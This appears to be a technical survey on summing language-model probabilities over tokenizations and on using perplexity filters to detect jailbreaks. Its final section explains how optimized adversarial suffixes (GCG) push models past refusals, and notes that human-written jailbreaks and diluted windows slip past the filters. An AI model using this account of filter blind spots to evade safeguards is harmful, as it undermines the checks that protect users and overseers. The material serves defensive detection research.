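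where t\* is the canonical tokenization. One pass through the model gives P(t\*), and Z is the same for every text. If Z were 0.9, the surprisal of every text would fall by 0.15 bits. A detector that uses total surprisal would rank its inputs exactly as before and have the same AUROC.

Generating text with this model is harder, because its next-token probabilities depend on how likely every possible continuation is to remain canonical. Vieira, Liu and colleagues describe a version that needs less computation, which removes invalid tokens at each step and rescales the rest. Unlike division by Z, this changes the scores of different texts by different amounts, but the changes are small. Hayase and colleagues found that it lowered average loss by 0.00029 natural-log units per byte for OLMo 2 1B, or about 0.4 bits for a 1,000-byte text, and by 0.00021 units per byte for the 7B model. These figures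 include the probability of all invalid next tokens, regardless of the text they would lead to, so they don't measure how much a particular string's other tokenizations contribute to its sum.

### Two meanings of "exact"

An exact string probability can be a sum over every path or over the canonical paths only. In their comparison of methods, Hayase and colleagues mark their own method and that of Phan and colleagues as exact except for the probability on invalid sequences. Only the full cover is exact without this qualification.

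| Method | Paths included | Main requirement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice recurrence | All | Each token depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens | Proportional to the length of the string |
| Full cover (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues) | All | Each token adds at least one character | Up to exponential in the length |
| Backward search (Phan and colleagues) | Canonical | Invalid sequences have zero probability | At most n × ℓ model runs, then a constant number per further byte |
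| ByteSampler (Hayase and colleagues) | Canonical | Byte-pair encoding | Canonical tokens plus a constant |
| Division by Z (Vieira, Liu and colleagues) | Canonical | Complete text; Z is known or irrelevant | One ordinary pass |

The two meanings differ most for complete strings. The canonical-only cover of an unfinished string can have many members because the last word could continue in many ways, but a complete string has only one canonical tokenization, so the sum has one term. The same is true of a chat message if a special token marks its end, because no ordinary token can extend across that boundary. The "exact" probability of the message is then the probability of its canonical path, which an ordinary pass already provides.

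A canonical-only method therefore omits the full sum's correction to the standard score. This correction can be small, as for "cab" (0.20 bits), or large, as for "Hypnopaturist" (11.3 bits).

If the input has a non-canonical split, such as c / a / b, a model restricted to canonical sequences provides no more information than a round-trip check. Combining its P(x) with the original model's probability for the received path gives only the lower bound that two ordinary passes already provide.

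The canonical-only methods are useful for detection when a text stops mid-word or when an operator wants a surprisal for each byte. Byte-level scores could show where in a long prompt an unusual passage begins, regardless of token boundaries. Hayase and colleagues cut off English passages at random points and measured OLMo 2 1B's surprisal for the next character. It was 6.94 bits with direct tokenization of the unfinished text and 0.87 bits with ByteSampler. A detector that scored arbitrary excerpts using direct tokenization would mistake many ordinary word fragments for highly unusual text.

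## How can the sum be estimated or bounded?

A detector needs an estimate of P(x) only accurate enough to place an input above or below a threshold. Researchers have found two ways to do this without summing over every tokenization. One is to score a random sample of tokenizations and extrapolate to the rest, which gives an estimate with an unknown error. The other is to add up the probabilities of the tokenizations found by a search and bound how much the rest could contribute. This gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds, but the upper bound is rarely useful for long texts.

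### Importance sampling and its bias

One could let the model generate text freely and count how often x comes out, but most sentences would practically never appear. Importance sampling draws only tokenizations of x, using a second distribution called the proposal, Q(t | x). The estimate is an average over K draws:

P(x) ≈ (1/K) Σ P(tₖ) / Q(tₖ | x)

Dividing by Q corrects for how often the proposal picks each path. A path picked a quarter of the time counts for four times its probability when picked, so on average it contributes P(t). These averages add up to P(x), so the estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every path that has nonzero probability under the model. The estimate leaves out any path the proposal cannot produce.

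In the version of "cab" whose paths have probabilities 0.0100, 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001, P(x) = 0.0110. If the proposal picks each path with probability 1/4, a single draw gives an estimate of 0.0400, 0.0024, 0.0012 or 0.0004. These average 0.0110, but three of them are far too low and the other is almost four times P(x).

The corresponding surprisals are 4.64, 8.70, 9.70 and 11.29 bits. They average 8.58 bits, while the true string surprisal is 6.51 bits. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. Taking the negative logarithm of an unbiased estimate of P(x) therefore overestimates the string surprisal on average.

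More draws reduce this bias, as long as the program averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, as Cao and Rimell recommend. With 30 draws, the overstatement for "cab" would be about 0.06 bits. Averaging the 30 logarithms instead would leave it at 2.08 bits.

The bias can be larger than the correction the sum is meant to provide. On German web text, Cao and Rimell measured a perplexity of 194.0 per word along the canonical path. The full sum cannot give a higher perplexity, but their estimate from 128 independent draws was 206.9. When they added the canonical path's probability exactly and sampled only the other paths, without repeats, the estimate fell to 192.8. A detector that used independent draws might therefore raise the scores of rare technical words, which the full sum should lower.

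An unbiased estimate can give a lower bound on P(x) that holds with high probability. Because the estimate is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds P(x) by b bits or more with probability at most 2⁻ᵇ. Dividing the estimate by 128, a margin of 7 bits, therefore gives a number below P(x) at least 99.2% of the time. There is no similar limit on how far the estimate can fall below P(x), because the draws may miss a path that contributes much of the sum.

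A confidence interval computed from the draws can miss probability on paths that weren't drawn. Chirkova and colleagues calculate 90% intervals by repeatedly resampling their 30 draws. If all 30 are the canonical path, every ratio is identical and the interval has zero width, however much probability the other paths have.

### Three proposals

The ideal proposal is the model's own P(t | x), because every ratio would then equal P(x) and one draw would be enough. Nobody can sample from it directly for long texts, so each method uses a proposal that takes less compute to sample from.

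Cao and Rimell use a unigram tokenizer, which gives each token a fixed score, so they can sample tokenizations from the lattice and compute each one's exact Q without calling the language model. The language model then scores 128 tokenizations of each document in parallel. Each dataset took 15 to 30 minutes on a cluster of Google's TPU chips, or roughly two to four seconds per document for the datasets with 500 documents.

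Giving every occurrence of a word in a document the same split also improved the proposal, since the model assigns a very low probability to a changed split. Even so, only about five of the 128 tokenizations contributed much to the sum in a test on scientific abstracts. The tokenizer's probabilities differ from the language model's, so most of the scoring is wasted. The method also needs a tokenizer that assigns probabilities, which byte-pair encoding does not do.

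The proposal of Chirkova and colleagues works with any tokenizer. It divides the text into blocks, roughly one per word, and handles them from left to right:

- List the tokenizations of the block, keeping at most M = 128 of those with the fewest tokens.
- Score each with the language model, given the tokens already chosen for the earlier blocks.
- Rescale the scores so that they add up to one, and draw one tokenization.

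One draw for the whole text takes up to M evaluations per block, and Chirkova and colleagues used 30 draws. With M = 128, a text of 100 words takes at most 100 × 128 × 30 = 384,000 evaluations, although short words have far fewer than 128 tokenizations. The blocks must run in order because each depends on the previous choices. But the proposal stays close to the model's own distribution, and the estimates were quite precise for short sentences where the exact sum was available. Chirkova and colleagues designed the method for analysis and say it takes a relatively large amount of computation for production use.

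Geh and colleagues use one-step look-ahead, which needs only one model call per token. At each step, the program keeps only the tokens that the rest of the string starts with, rescales their probabilities, and draws one. For "cab", suppose the model gives the first token a probability of 0.0100 for cab, 0.0020 for ca and 0.0008 for c. These add up to 0.0128, so the program starts with ca in 16% of draws. But the model gives b a probability of only 0.30 after ca, so the path ca / b has 5% of the string's probability. Geh and colleagues call the proposal "greedy and myopic" because it cannot take the next step into account.

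Look-ahead sampling is still much better than picking paths uniformly. For "cab", a single look-ahead draw overstates the surprisal by an average of 0.12 bits, compared with 2.08 bits for a uniform draw. On real strings short enough to check, Geh and colleagues found that the look-ahead estimate converged slowly to the true sum and that the canonical path's probability was just as close. The estimates that differed greatly from the canonical probability came from samples that didn't include the canonical path. An operator can avoid that failure by scoring the canonical path separately.

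### Scoring paths without generating them

Look-ahead generates each tokenization one token at a time, in successive model calls. If the tokenization already exists, the model can score it in a single pass. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* therefore picks tokenizations without the language model and uses the model only to score them.

Much of the non-canonical probability lies on paths that differ only slightly from the canonical one, so the method first lists every path that splits a single canonical token in two. For "cab", these are ca / b and c / ab, which together with the canonical path account for 0.0109 of the total probability of 0.0110. A 100-byte text of 25 four-byte tokens has at most 75 such paths. The method then adds random paths from the lattice, limiting the number of tokens in each because long paths made of tiny tokens are usually very improbable.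 Drawing 10,000 paths for a 300-letter sentence takes slightly less than a second on an ordinary processor.

All the paths are distinct, so the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on P(x), and each additional path can only raise it. Computing this bound doesn't require dividing by Q, and the result doesn't depend on how well the proposal matches the model.

The paper compared this method with look-ahead sampling by having models answer multiple-choice questions. Each method used 1,000 samples per answer to estimate the total probability of the answer's non-canonical paths, and the model chose the answer with the highest total. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the tests.

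| Model and test | Canonical path | Look-ahead sampling | Lattice paths | Speedup over look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, medical questions | 36.6 | 40.7 | 39.0 | 8.6× |
| Llama 2 13B, ARC science questions | 68.6 | 65.3 | 61.9 | 5.4× |
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC science questions | 47.7 | 36.9 | 38.2 | 1.4× |
| Gemma 3 27B, ARC science questions | 93.4 | 52.8 | 81.1 | 22.9× |
| Gemma 3 27B, OpenBookQA | 84.0 | 46.0 | 67.5 | 36.5× |

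Lattice paths were faster in every test. They also gave more correct answers with Gemma, often by a wide margin, but slightly fewer with Llama. In a translation test, where the models chose among four candidates, the methods performed about equally well, and lattice paths were 2.1 to 10.0 times as fast.

Correct answers are only indirect evidence that an estimate is close to the true sum. Comparing the estimate with the lattice total is a better test, because the lattice total is a lower bound and any estimate below it must be too low. Look-ahead sampling fell below it for 52% to 83% of the texts, depending on the model and dataset. An unbiased estimator can behave this way if its rare overestimates are large, as in the uniform draws for "cab". The paper suggests that it also happens partly because look-ahead ranks paths differently from the original model. The average rank correlation between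 the two was only 0.58 to 0.80.

The lattice method underestimates the sum for long texts, because paths that change one token miss the combinations of several changes. Suppose each word in a 100-word text independently has 1% of its probability on one alternative split. The full sum is then 1.45 bits above the canonical path, and single changes recover 1.01 of those bits. With 1,000 words, the full difference is 14.5 bits, but single changes recover only 3.5. Random lattice paths are unlikely to make up the difference, because there are so many combinations.

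### Beam search over covers

Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues apply beam search to a string's cover, the set of token sequences needed to compute its prefix probability. Their program builds these sequences from left to right and, after each character, keeps only the most probable ones, up to the beam width. It treats sequences that differ only in an unfinished last token as one group, so a beam of width 8 can hold thousands of possible endings. With a fixed width, the work grows linearly with the string's length.

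They tested four models on the first 4,000 bytes of a Wikipedia test set, using one L40S graphics card.

| Model | Bits per byte, canonical path | Bits per byte, width 8 | Bytes per second, width 2 | Bytes per second, width 8 | Bytes per second, width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.76 | 0.64 | 115 | 65 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.53 | 36 | 27 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.93 | 0.76 | 37 | 27 | 3.0 |
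| Phi-4 14B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 21 | 17 | 2.4 |

They measured the error by comparing the next-byte predictions with those of a beam of width 128, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. For the smallest model, the distance fell from 0.00025 at width 2 to 0.00004 at width 8 and hardly changed after that. The width-128 beam is itself an approximation, so these figures show that the predictions stabilize as the beam widens, but not how close they are to the exact answer.

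The drop in bits per byte is far larger than the gaps that Chirkova and colleagues estimated by sampling, most of which were below 0.5%. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues attribute the drop to the probability of non-canonical paths and add that the most likely path was often non-canonical. A few paths account for nearly all of the drop, since widening the beam from 2 to 128 changed the result by less than 0.002 bits per byte for every model.

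If the beam is too narrow, the search can lose every path that matches the text, as sometimes happened at width 1. In a further experiment, aggressive pruning produced infinite surprisal. A detector would then flag a harmless input because of a search error. Models trained with randomized tokenization would need wide beams.

A detector that needs a guaranteed lower bound also has to add up the probabilities of the paths still in the beam rather than multiply the program's byte predictions. The program predicts each byte by dividing by the total probability still in the beam, which leaves out dropped paths, so the product of the predictions can exceed P(x). If the program drops the path beginning with c after the first letter of "cab", the remaining paths add up to 0.0106, a valid lower bound. The product of the byte predictions is 0.0128 × 1 × (0.0106 / 0.0120) = 0.0113, which is above the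 true 0.0110.

The method is already used for work that can be done in advance. Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, train a small model to imitate a larger one that has a different tokenizer. Because the two models share no vocabulary, the small one learns from the larger one's byte probabilities. Singh and colleagues compute these by beam search with a width of 10, dropping any path with less than 1% of the best path's probability. On four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a sample of 100 to 150 bytes took about 10.4 seconds. Many samples ran at once, so a whole training dataset took about two days. That delay per sample is acceptable for preparing training data but would be a long wait for a chatbot's reply.

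### Bounds from both sides

A search can also give an upper bound if it records what it drops. Every tokenization of x is either a path that the search completed or a continuation of exactly one partial path that it dropped. The continuations of a partial path cannot have more probability in total than the partial path itself. Let L be the sum of the completed paths and R the sum of the dropped partial paths, each taken at the point where the search dropped it. Then

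L ≤ P(x) ≤ U, where U = L + R

For "cab", suppose the search completes cab and ca / b but drops the partial path c. Then L = 0.0100 + 0.0006 = 0.0106 and R = 0.0008, so U = 0.0114. The string surprisal is between 6.45 and 6.56 bits, an interval of width log₂ (U / L) = 0.105 bits. Finding this interval takes two model calls, one for the first token and one for the token after ca. A third call, to extend c, would add c / ab to L and leave only c / a unresolved, with a probability of 0.0002, which would shrink the interval to 0.026 bits.

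Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use bounds of the same form for a different quantity, the probability that a model's response has a given property, such as containing no private data. The lower bound is the total probability of the completed responses that have the property. The upper bound adds the probability of all unfinished responses, so the gap between the bounds is the unresolved probability. The program always extends the most probable unfinished response. The paper proves that no other order needs fewer model calls to resolve every response above a chosen probability. The bounds hold at every step, so the program can stop at any time. Compared with a sampling-based verifier with the same budget, it identified up to 7.6 times as many prompts as risky.

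The tokenization problem is easier in one respect, because a program can discard a token as soon as it fails to match the string, whereas Wadhwa and colleagues generally have to wait for the end of a response to check it. For applications that need only the lower bound, a further parallel is *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which uses a modified beam search to bound the chance that a model reproduces a passage almost word for word, with a fraction of the computation that random sampling needs.

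The upper bound becomes useless for most long texts. Suppose a text has a surprisal of 1,000 bits along its best path, and the search drops an unusual split of the first word with a probability of 2⁻²⁵. That partial path covers only one word, and the rest of the text could follow it with a probability as high as 1, so U is at least 2⁻²⁵ and the interval extends from at most 25 bits to 1,000. To narrow the interval to one bit, the search would have to keep extending the alternatives until their combined probability was no greater than L, about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would usually require far too many paths.

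An upper bound is therefore practical mainly for short strings, such as a username, a search query or a single suspicious word. For a word inside a longer text, the operator can fix the tokenization of everything before it and bound the word's probability in that context. This can show whether the word's split is unusual, but it doesn't establish anything certain about the text as a whole.

### What each bound can decide

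A higher P(x) makes the text less surprising, but it makes any one tokenization path more surprising, because that path is a smaller share of the total. A lower bound on P(x) therefore gives an upper bound on the text's surprisal and a lower bound on the path's surprisal, while an upper bound on P(x) gives the reverse.

| Score | What L can do | What U can do |
|---|---|---|
| String surprisal | Clear an input: the score is at most −log₂ L | Flag an input: the score is at least −log₂ U |
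| Path surprisal of t | Flag an input: the score is at least log₂ (L / P(t)) | Clear an input: the score is at most log₂ (U / P(t)) |

Suppose a detector flags strings with a surprisal above 6.6 bits. The canonical path of "cab" has 6.64 bits and would trigger an alarm, but L implies that the string's surprisal is at most 6.56, so the detector can clear the input. With a threshold of 6.4 bits, the detector could flag the string, because U implies a surprisal of at least 6.45. A threshold of 6.5 lies between these two limits, so the bounds don't determine whether to flag the string. Wadhwa and colleagues call such cases "open". The operator can then continue the search or use a default.

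Suppose the threshold for path surprisal is 5 bits. If the input arrives as c / a / b, its path surprisal is at least log₂ (0.0106 / 0.0001) = 6.73 bits by the lower bound L, so the detector can flag it. If the input arrives as the single token cab, its path surprisal is at most 0.19 bits by the upper bound U, so the detector can clear it.

An importance-sampling estimate with the 7-bit margin can replace L in these decisions, with an error rate of at most 0.8%, but it cannot replace U.

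For string surprisal, the canonical path's probability can serve as L. If that path's surprisal is below the threshold, the string's exact surprisal is too, and the input can be cleared without further computation. Only inputs that the ordinary score would flag need a better lower bound, which may clear some of them. Since most traffic should fall below the threshold, this second check could take far longer per input than the first. For long inputs that it fails to clear, the operator would usually have no useful upper bound on the sum and would have to rely on the ordinary score.

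For path surprisal, more paths improve on the two-pass comparison mainly when the canonical split is itself improbable, as with "Hypnopaturist".

The suitability ratings in the table below follow from the costs and assume that a user is waiting for a reply.

| Method | Result for P(x) | Model calls | Can the calls run in parallel? | Screening live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical path | Lower bound | 1 | Only one call | Suitable |
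| Received and canonical paths | Lower bound | 2 | Yes | Suitable |
| Unigram-tokenizer proposal | Estimate | 1 per draw; 128 in the tests | Yes | Second check only; needs a tokenizer with probabilities |
| Word-block proposal | Estimate | Up to 128 per word and draw; 30 draws | Within a word, but words run in order | Unsuitable |
| One-step look-ahead | Estimate | 1 per token and draw | Across draws, but tokens run in order | Unsuitable |
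| Near-canonical and random lattice paths | Lower bound | 1 per path; 1,000 in the tests | Yes | Second check, with fewer paths |
| Beam search over covers | Approximation; lower bound if the program adds up completed paths | Grows with text length and beam width | Across paths, but positions run in order | Too slow for long prompts; suitable offline |
| Search that records dropped paths | Lower and upper bounds | 1 per extended path | Partly | Short strings only |

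## How much probability lies outside the canonical tokenization?

All the estimates and bounds on P(x) are meant to recover the probability that the canonical path leaves out. The gap is the canonical path's surprisal minus the string surprisal, and it measures this missing probability in bits. In most measurements on ordinary English prose, the gap is a few bits per thousand characters, out of about a thousand bits in total. It is larger for tweets, rare words and languages with little training data.

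### Gaps for whole texts

Cao and Rimell trained one English and one German model on news articles, then compared the perplexity per word of the canonical tokenization with that of their best estimate of the full sum over all tokenizations. On held-out English news, using the full sum lowered perplexity only from 22.62 to 22.56. The difference was larger on text less like the training data, reaching 1.9% on English scientific abstracts (from 179.20 to 175.87) and 0.9% on German web pages.

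These percentage drops in perplexity correspond to smaller percentage drops in surprisal, because perplexity is exponential in surprisal. A 1.9% drop from 179.20 is 0.027 bits per word, out of 7.49. For a 200-word abstract, the gap would be about 5 bits out of a total surprisal of about 1,500, so using the full sum changes the score by less than 0.4%.

Chirkova and colleagues measured the gap directly in bits per character for two models that others had trained, GPT-2 (about 125 million parameters) and the multilingual BLOOM (1.7 billion). They joined short texts into sequences of 800 tokens and scored up to 100 sequences per dataset, though they had only 63 for news, 12 for C++ code and 6 for Python code. Most of the texts were newer than the models or otherwise absent from their training data. The table converts some of the results to bits per 1,000 characters.

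| Model and text | Canonical path, bits | Gap, bits | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 942 | 2.8 | 0.30% |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 1,108 | 5.0 | 0.45% |
| GPT-2, Twitter | 1,961 | 30.7 | 1.56% |
| GPT-2, transcribed speech | 1,023 | 20.4 | 1.99% |
| BLOOM, transcribed speech | 902 | 2.0 | 0.23% |
| BLOOM, Twitter | 1,789 | 23.6 | 1.32% |
| BLOOM, French | 800 | 0.8 | 0.10% |
| BLOOM, Urdu | 879 | 8.8 | 1.00% |
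| BLOOM, Basque | 1,243 | 16.3 | 1.31% |
| BLOOM, C++ code | 605 | 5.9 | 0.98% |

The gap depends on the model as much as on the text. Transcripts of White House speeches have the highest relative gap in the table under GPT-2 and one of the lowest under BLOOM. An operator therefore can't reuse one model's threshold for another.

The gap is also small compared with the differences between ordinary kinds of text. Under GPT-2, 1,000 characters of tweets have 1,019 more bits than 1,000 characters of news. Summing over all tokenizations reduces this difference by 28 bits, so it hardly affects which texts score highest.

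### Rare words account for most of it

Chirkova and colleagues also sorted the words of Wikipedia articles by the share of probability that GPT-2 gives to the canonical tokenization. The column in bits shows the negative base-2 logarithm of that share.

| Canonical share | Gap per word, bits | Share of words | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.999 | Below 0.0015 | 90% | many, larger, amphibians |
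| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.0015 to 0.015 | 6.1% | crocodiles, whenever, sailed |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.015 to 0.15 | 2.2% | warships, propelled, Metoposaurus |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.15 to 1 | 0.7% | ironclad, paedomorphic, Peltobatrachus |
| Below 0.5 | Above 1 | 0.7% | temnospondyls, brevirostrine, semiaquatic |

In a typical 1,000 words, the 900 most predictable together contribute at most 1.3 bits to the gap, while the seven in the bottom row contribute at least 7.

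Common words have small gaps because the tokenizer usually keeps them whole and that token appears many times in the model's training data. Rare words break into several pieces, and the training data has few examples of which pieces the tokenizer uses. In the tweets, 83% of the splits sampled for frequent words were a single token, compared with 31% for words with a frequency below one in 10,000. The sampler chose a non-canonical split for 2.2% of the frequent words and 7.5% of the rare ones.

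The canonical split can also cut across the parts of a word, as in the two examples from Geh and colleagues. "Tongueless" has a gap of only about 1 bit, because its canonical split has nearly half the probability. "Hypnopaturist" has a gap of 11.3 bits, about the same as the gap for 4,000 characters of news under GPT-2.

Cao and Rimell looked for a way to predict which texts have a large gap using little computation. They measured the entropy (uncertainty) of their tokenizer's distribution over possible splits, which doesn't require running the language model. Its rank correlation with the gap was 0.57 for English and 0.49 for German. Texts with high entropy tended to have larger gaps, but some texts with low entropy also had large gaps. A detector that computed the full sum only for high-entropy texts would miss those.

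### Why models write non-canonical text

The evidence on given texts is less detailed for models newer than GPT-2 (2019) and BLOOM (2022). Geh and colleagues never found the estimated sum meaningfully above the canonical path's probability for Gemma, Llama 2 and Mamba, though their look-ahead sampling may have missed some of the probability on other tokenizations. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* also found most of the probability on the canonical path for Llama 2 and Gemma 3.

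Text that the models write themselves provides further evidence. A model generates tokens, not characters, so it sometimes produces a non-canonical path, and it does so as often as its probabilities imply. Vieira, Liu and colleagues estimated how much of a model's total probability lies on canonical sequences. The scores they report imply about 35% for Llama 3.2 1B, 55% for Llama 3.2 3B and 38% for Llama 3.1 8B. If these models write freely, without a prompt, then roughly half or more of their texts contain at least one non-canonical split. (The researchers used a fast test that occasionally misjudges unusual whitespace, so the figures are approximate.)

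This is compatible with a canonical share near one for almost every word. If each word has a 99.9% chance of getting its canonical split, a 1,000-word text has a 0.999^1000, or 37%, chance of being canonical throughout. A share of 38% corresponds to a gap of only 1.4 bits. By Jensen's inequality, the average gap over the model's own texts is at least that large, and it could be much larger if a few texts have nearly all their probability on non-canonical tokenizations.

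The share of canonical texts falls with length because a text is canonical only if the model keeps its tokenization canonical at every step. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* that adding tokens to a non-canonical sequence never makes it canonical. The proof covers byte-pair encoding and two other common types of tokenizer, with some exceptions involving whitespace and English contractions.

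Wolf and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B, after ordinary fine-tuning, had a tokenization error rate of 0.0001 per token when it always chose its most likely next token. If errors were independent, about 1% of 100-token outputs and 10% of 1,000-token outputs would contain at least one. Fine-tuning on answers with slightly randomized tokenization raised the rate to 0.017 per token, which would make 82% of 100-token outputs non-canonical.

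Most of the non-canonical samples that Geh and colleagues found were not English, and many were code or used non-Latin characters. The most frequent error that Vieira, Liu and colleagues recorded for Llama 3.1 8B was two wide spaces, the kind used in Chinese and Japanese, left as separate tokens when the tokenizer would have merged them. Other errors were in ordinary English words, such as "Riverside" split into "Rivers" and "ide", and the researchers saw no clear pattern in which words go wrong.

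Chatzi and colleagues asked models to translate, spell-check and paraphrase short Wikipedia texts, running each prompt 100 times. They also tested the models on math word problems. In German, the share of non-canonical outputs ranged from 6% to 22% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and from 5% to 29% for a Qwen model with 7 billion. Both models had their highest rate on the math problems. For a Gemini model, the share was below 1%.

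Some commercial services don't reveal the tokens of a reply but report their number, since customers pay by the token. If identical replies to the same prompt have different token counts, at least one must have a non-canonical tokenization. One of OpenAI's models produced such replies for at least 7% of the prompts in Turkish and Swahili. The true rate may be higher, because this method misses alternative tokenizations with the same number of tokens.

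Errors also tend to persist. When another OpenAI model translated longer texts into German and split a word in a non-canonical way, it split every later occurrence the same way in 88% of cases. This matches Cao and Rimell's finding that a repeated word is much less surprising if its split stays the same.

These errors matter to an operator whose software stores a model's replies as token IDs and sends them back as part of the conversation, because some inputs will have non-canonical tokenizations even though nobody has tampered with them.

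### A much larger estimate

The beam search by Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues gives one result that conflicts with the others. It implies a gap of 130 bits per 1,000 bytes (20%) for Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia text, compared with 0.45% for GPT-2.

At about six bytes per word, it comes to 0.8 bits per word, which is what we would see if the canonical split of a typical word had only 58% of the probability. If that were also true of text the model writes, almost no paragraph would be canonical throughout, but about 38% of the same model's samples are. The model didn't write the Wikipedia test set, so both figures could be correct. But the beam search's byte predictions can also overstate P(x), so the 20% figure needs an independent check, ideally by summing the probabilities of complete paths on the same text.

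### What the gap could tell a detector

The gap tends to grow as text moves away from the training data. String surprisal equals the surprisal of the canonical tokenization minus this gap, so using it tends to lower the scores of unfamiliar texts the most. The gap may still help detection, but a detector would have to use it as a separate score and treat high values as suspicious.

None of these studies measured the gap on adversarial suffixes, ciphers or a collection of misspelled text. The closest evidence comes from Chirkova and colleagues, who computed the gap exactly for seven short phrases, two of which contain made-up words. It was about 0.86 bits for "runspiration from quotes" and 0.50 bits for "Did organgatuangs fly", but only 0.0002 bits for "It's Friday today".

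The made-up words raise the gap, but only to levels that harmless text can also reach. Scaled to 1,000 characters, the two phrases would have gaps of 36 and 24 bits. Ordinary tweets average 31 bits under GPT-2 and 24 under BLOOM, so a threshold low enough to flag both phrases would also flag a large share of tweets.

The gap is hard to predict for a cipher or a random string. Such text is rare in training data, so the model may spread probability over more splits, which would widen the gap. But few long tokens match random letters, so the canonical tokenization has fewer plausible alternatives, which would narrow it. The gap could be different again for an optimized suffix made of whole words and word fragments.

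False alarms would also affect some users more than others. Under BLOOM, Basque has about 20 times the gap of French, and Urdu about 11 times. A threshold of 10 bits per 1,000 characters would flag the average Basque text and the average batch of tweets but pass the average French text. Raising it to 20 would pass the average Basque text, but an attack would be caught only if its gap were 25 times that of ordinary French. Separate thresholds for each language would reduce the problem, but specialist vocabulary would still cause false alarms. In a 500-character message, a single word like "Hypnopaturist" is enough to exceed either threshold.

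## How does perplexity-based jailbreak detection work, and would string probabilities improve it?

Perplexity filters flag prompts whose canonical tokenization is unusually improbable. Researchers proposed them in 2023 to detect jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. They were responding to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that uses an optimizer to choose the tokens of an adversarial suffix. The optimizer selects tokens that change the model's behavior, without regard to grammar, so the suffix is usually gibberish.

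### The first filters

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 attack prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. They also tested about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and requests for code. Most had a much lower perplexity than the attacks, but some had one ten times higher. These were mainly single words and short phrases that contained foreign words, formulas, code, misspellings or odd symbols.

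A single typo can greatly increase the perplexity of a short text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd".

Suffix attacks are rarely that short, because they contain a full request as well as the suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and the number of tokens. They used the F2 score to compare it with simple thresholds. This score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and gives more weight to the share of attacks caught.

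| Rule | F2, suffix attacks only | F2, including jailbreaks written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 87.0% | 83.3% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 91.6% | 87.2% |
| Classifier on perplexity and length | 99.1% | 94.2% |

Nearly all the suffix attacks had a perplexity above 400, so an F2 of 87.0% at that threshold implies that about four in ten flags were false alarms. These false alarms affected roughly 1% of the harmless prompts. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set with almost no false alarms, but it missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people, which had perplexities similar to those of ordinary text.

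Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, computed perplexity with the model under attack. They tested one filter that scores the whole prompt and another that splits it into ten-token chunks and takes the highest perplexity of any chunk. They set each threshold to the highest score among the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark, without attack suffixes. Both filters caught at least 99% of the GCG attacks on each of five models.

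The filters also flagged many ordinary instructions from another benchmark, AlpacaEval. On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter 8.9%, with a maximum of 16% for one model. This is partly because Jain and colleagues set the thresholds so that no AdvBench request would trigger the filter, without limiting false alarms on other text. They considered it untenable to refuse one in ten harmless prompts and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defenses instead.

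### Finding the odd part of a long prompt

Averaging over the whole prompt can hide an adversarial suffix. Suppose a prompt has 200 ordinary tokens at 4 bits each, followed by a 20-token suffix at 12 bits each. The total is 1,040 bits, or 4.73 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of 26, compared with 16 without the suffix. Neither value is unusual. A window that covers only the suffix has an average of 12 bits per token and a perplexity of 4,096.

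A window longer than the suffix also dilutes the signal. A 40-token window that contains the suffix and 20 ordinary tokens has an average surprisal of 8 bits per token and a perplexity of only 256. A very short window, however, can give ordinary text a high perplexity. A rare surname with a surprisal of 15 bits gives a one-token window a perplexity of 32,768, far above that of the suffix, but a ten-token window with the surname and nine ordinary tokens has a perplexity of 34. Jain and colleagues tried several window lengths on suffixes of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and ten-token windows worked best on average.

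The position of the window matters too. Fixed chunks can cut a ten-token suffix in half, which leaves each chunk with an average of 8 bits. A window that moves one token at a time avoids this without running the model again, because the surprisal of every token is already known.

Another approach labels each token as normal or adversarial. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares each token's probability under the language model with its probability under a uniform distribution. Adversarial tokens tend to be next to each other, so the method adds a penalty each time the label changes. Suppose the uniform distribution gives every token 10 bits and each label change adds a penalty of 8 bits. Labeling the 15-bit surname as adversarial would save 5 bits but add 16 bits in penalties for two label changes,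 so the surname stays normal. Labeling the 20-token suffix as adversarial saves 40 bits and adds only 8, because the label changes once. Dynamic programming finds the set of labels with the lowest total in time proportional to the prompt's length, and the operator can see from the labels which part of the prompt is suspicious.

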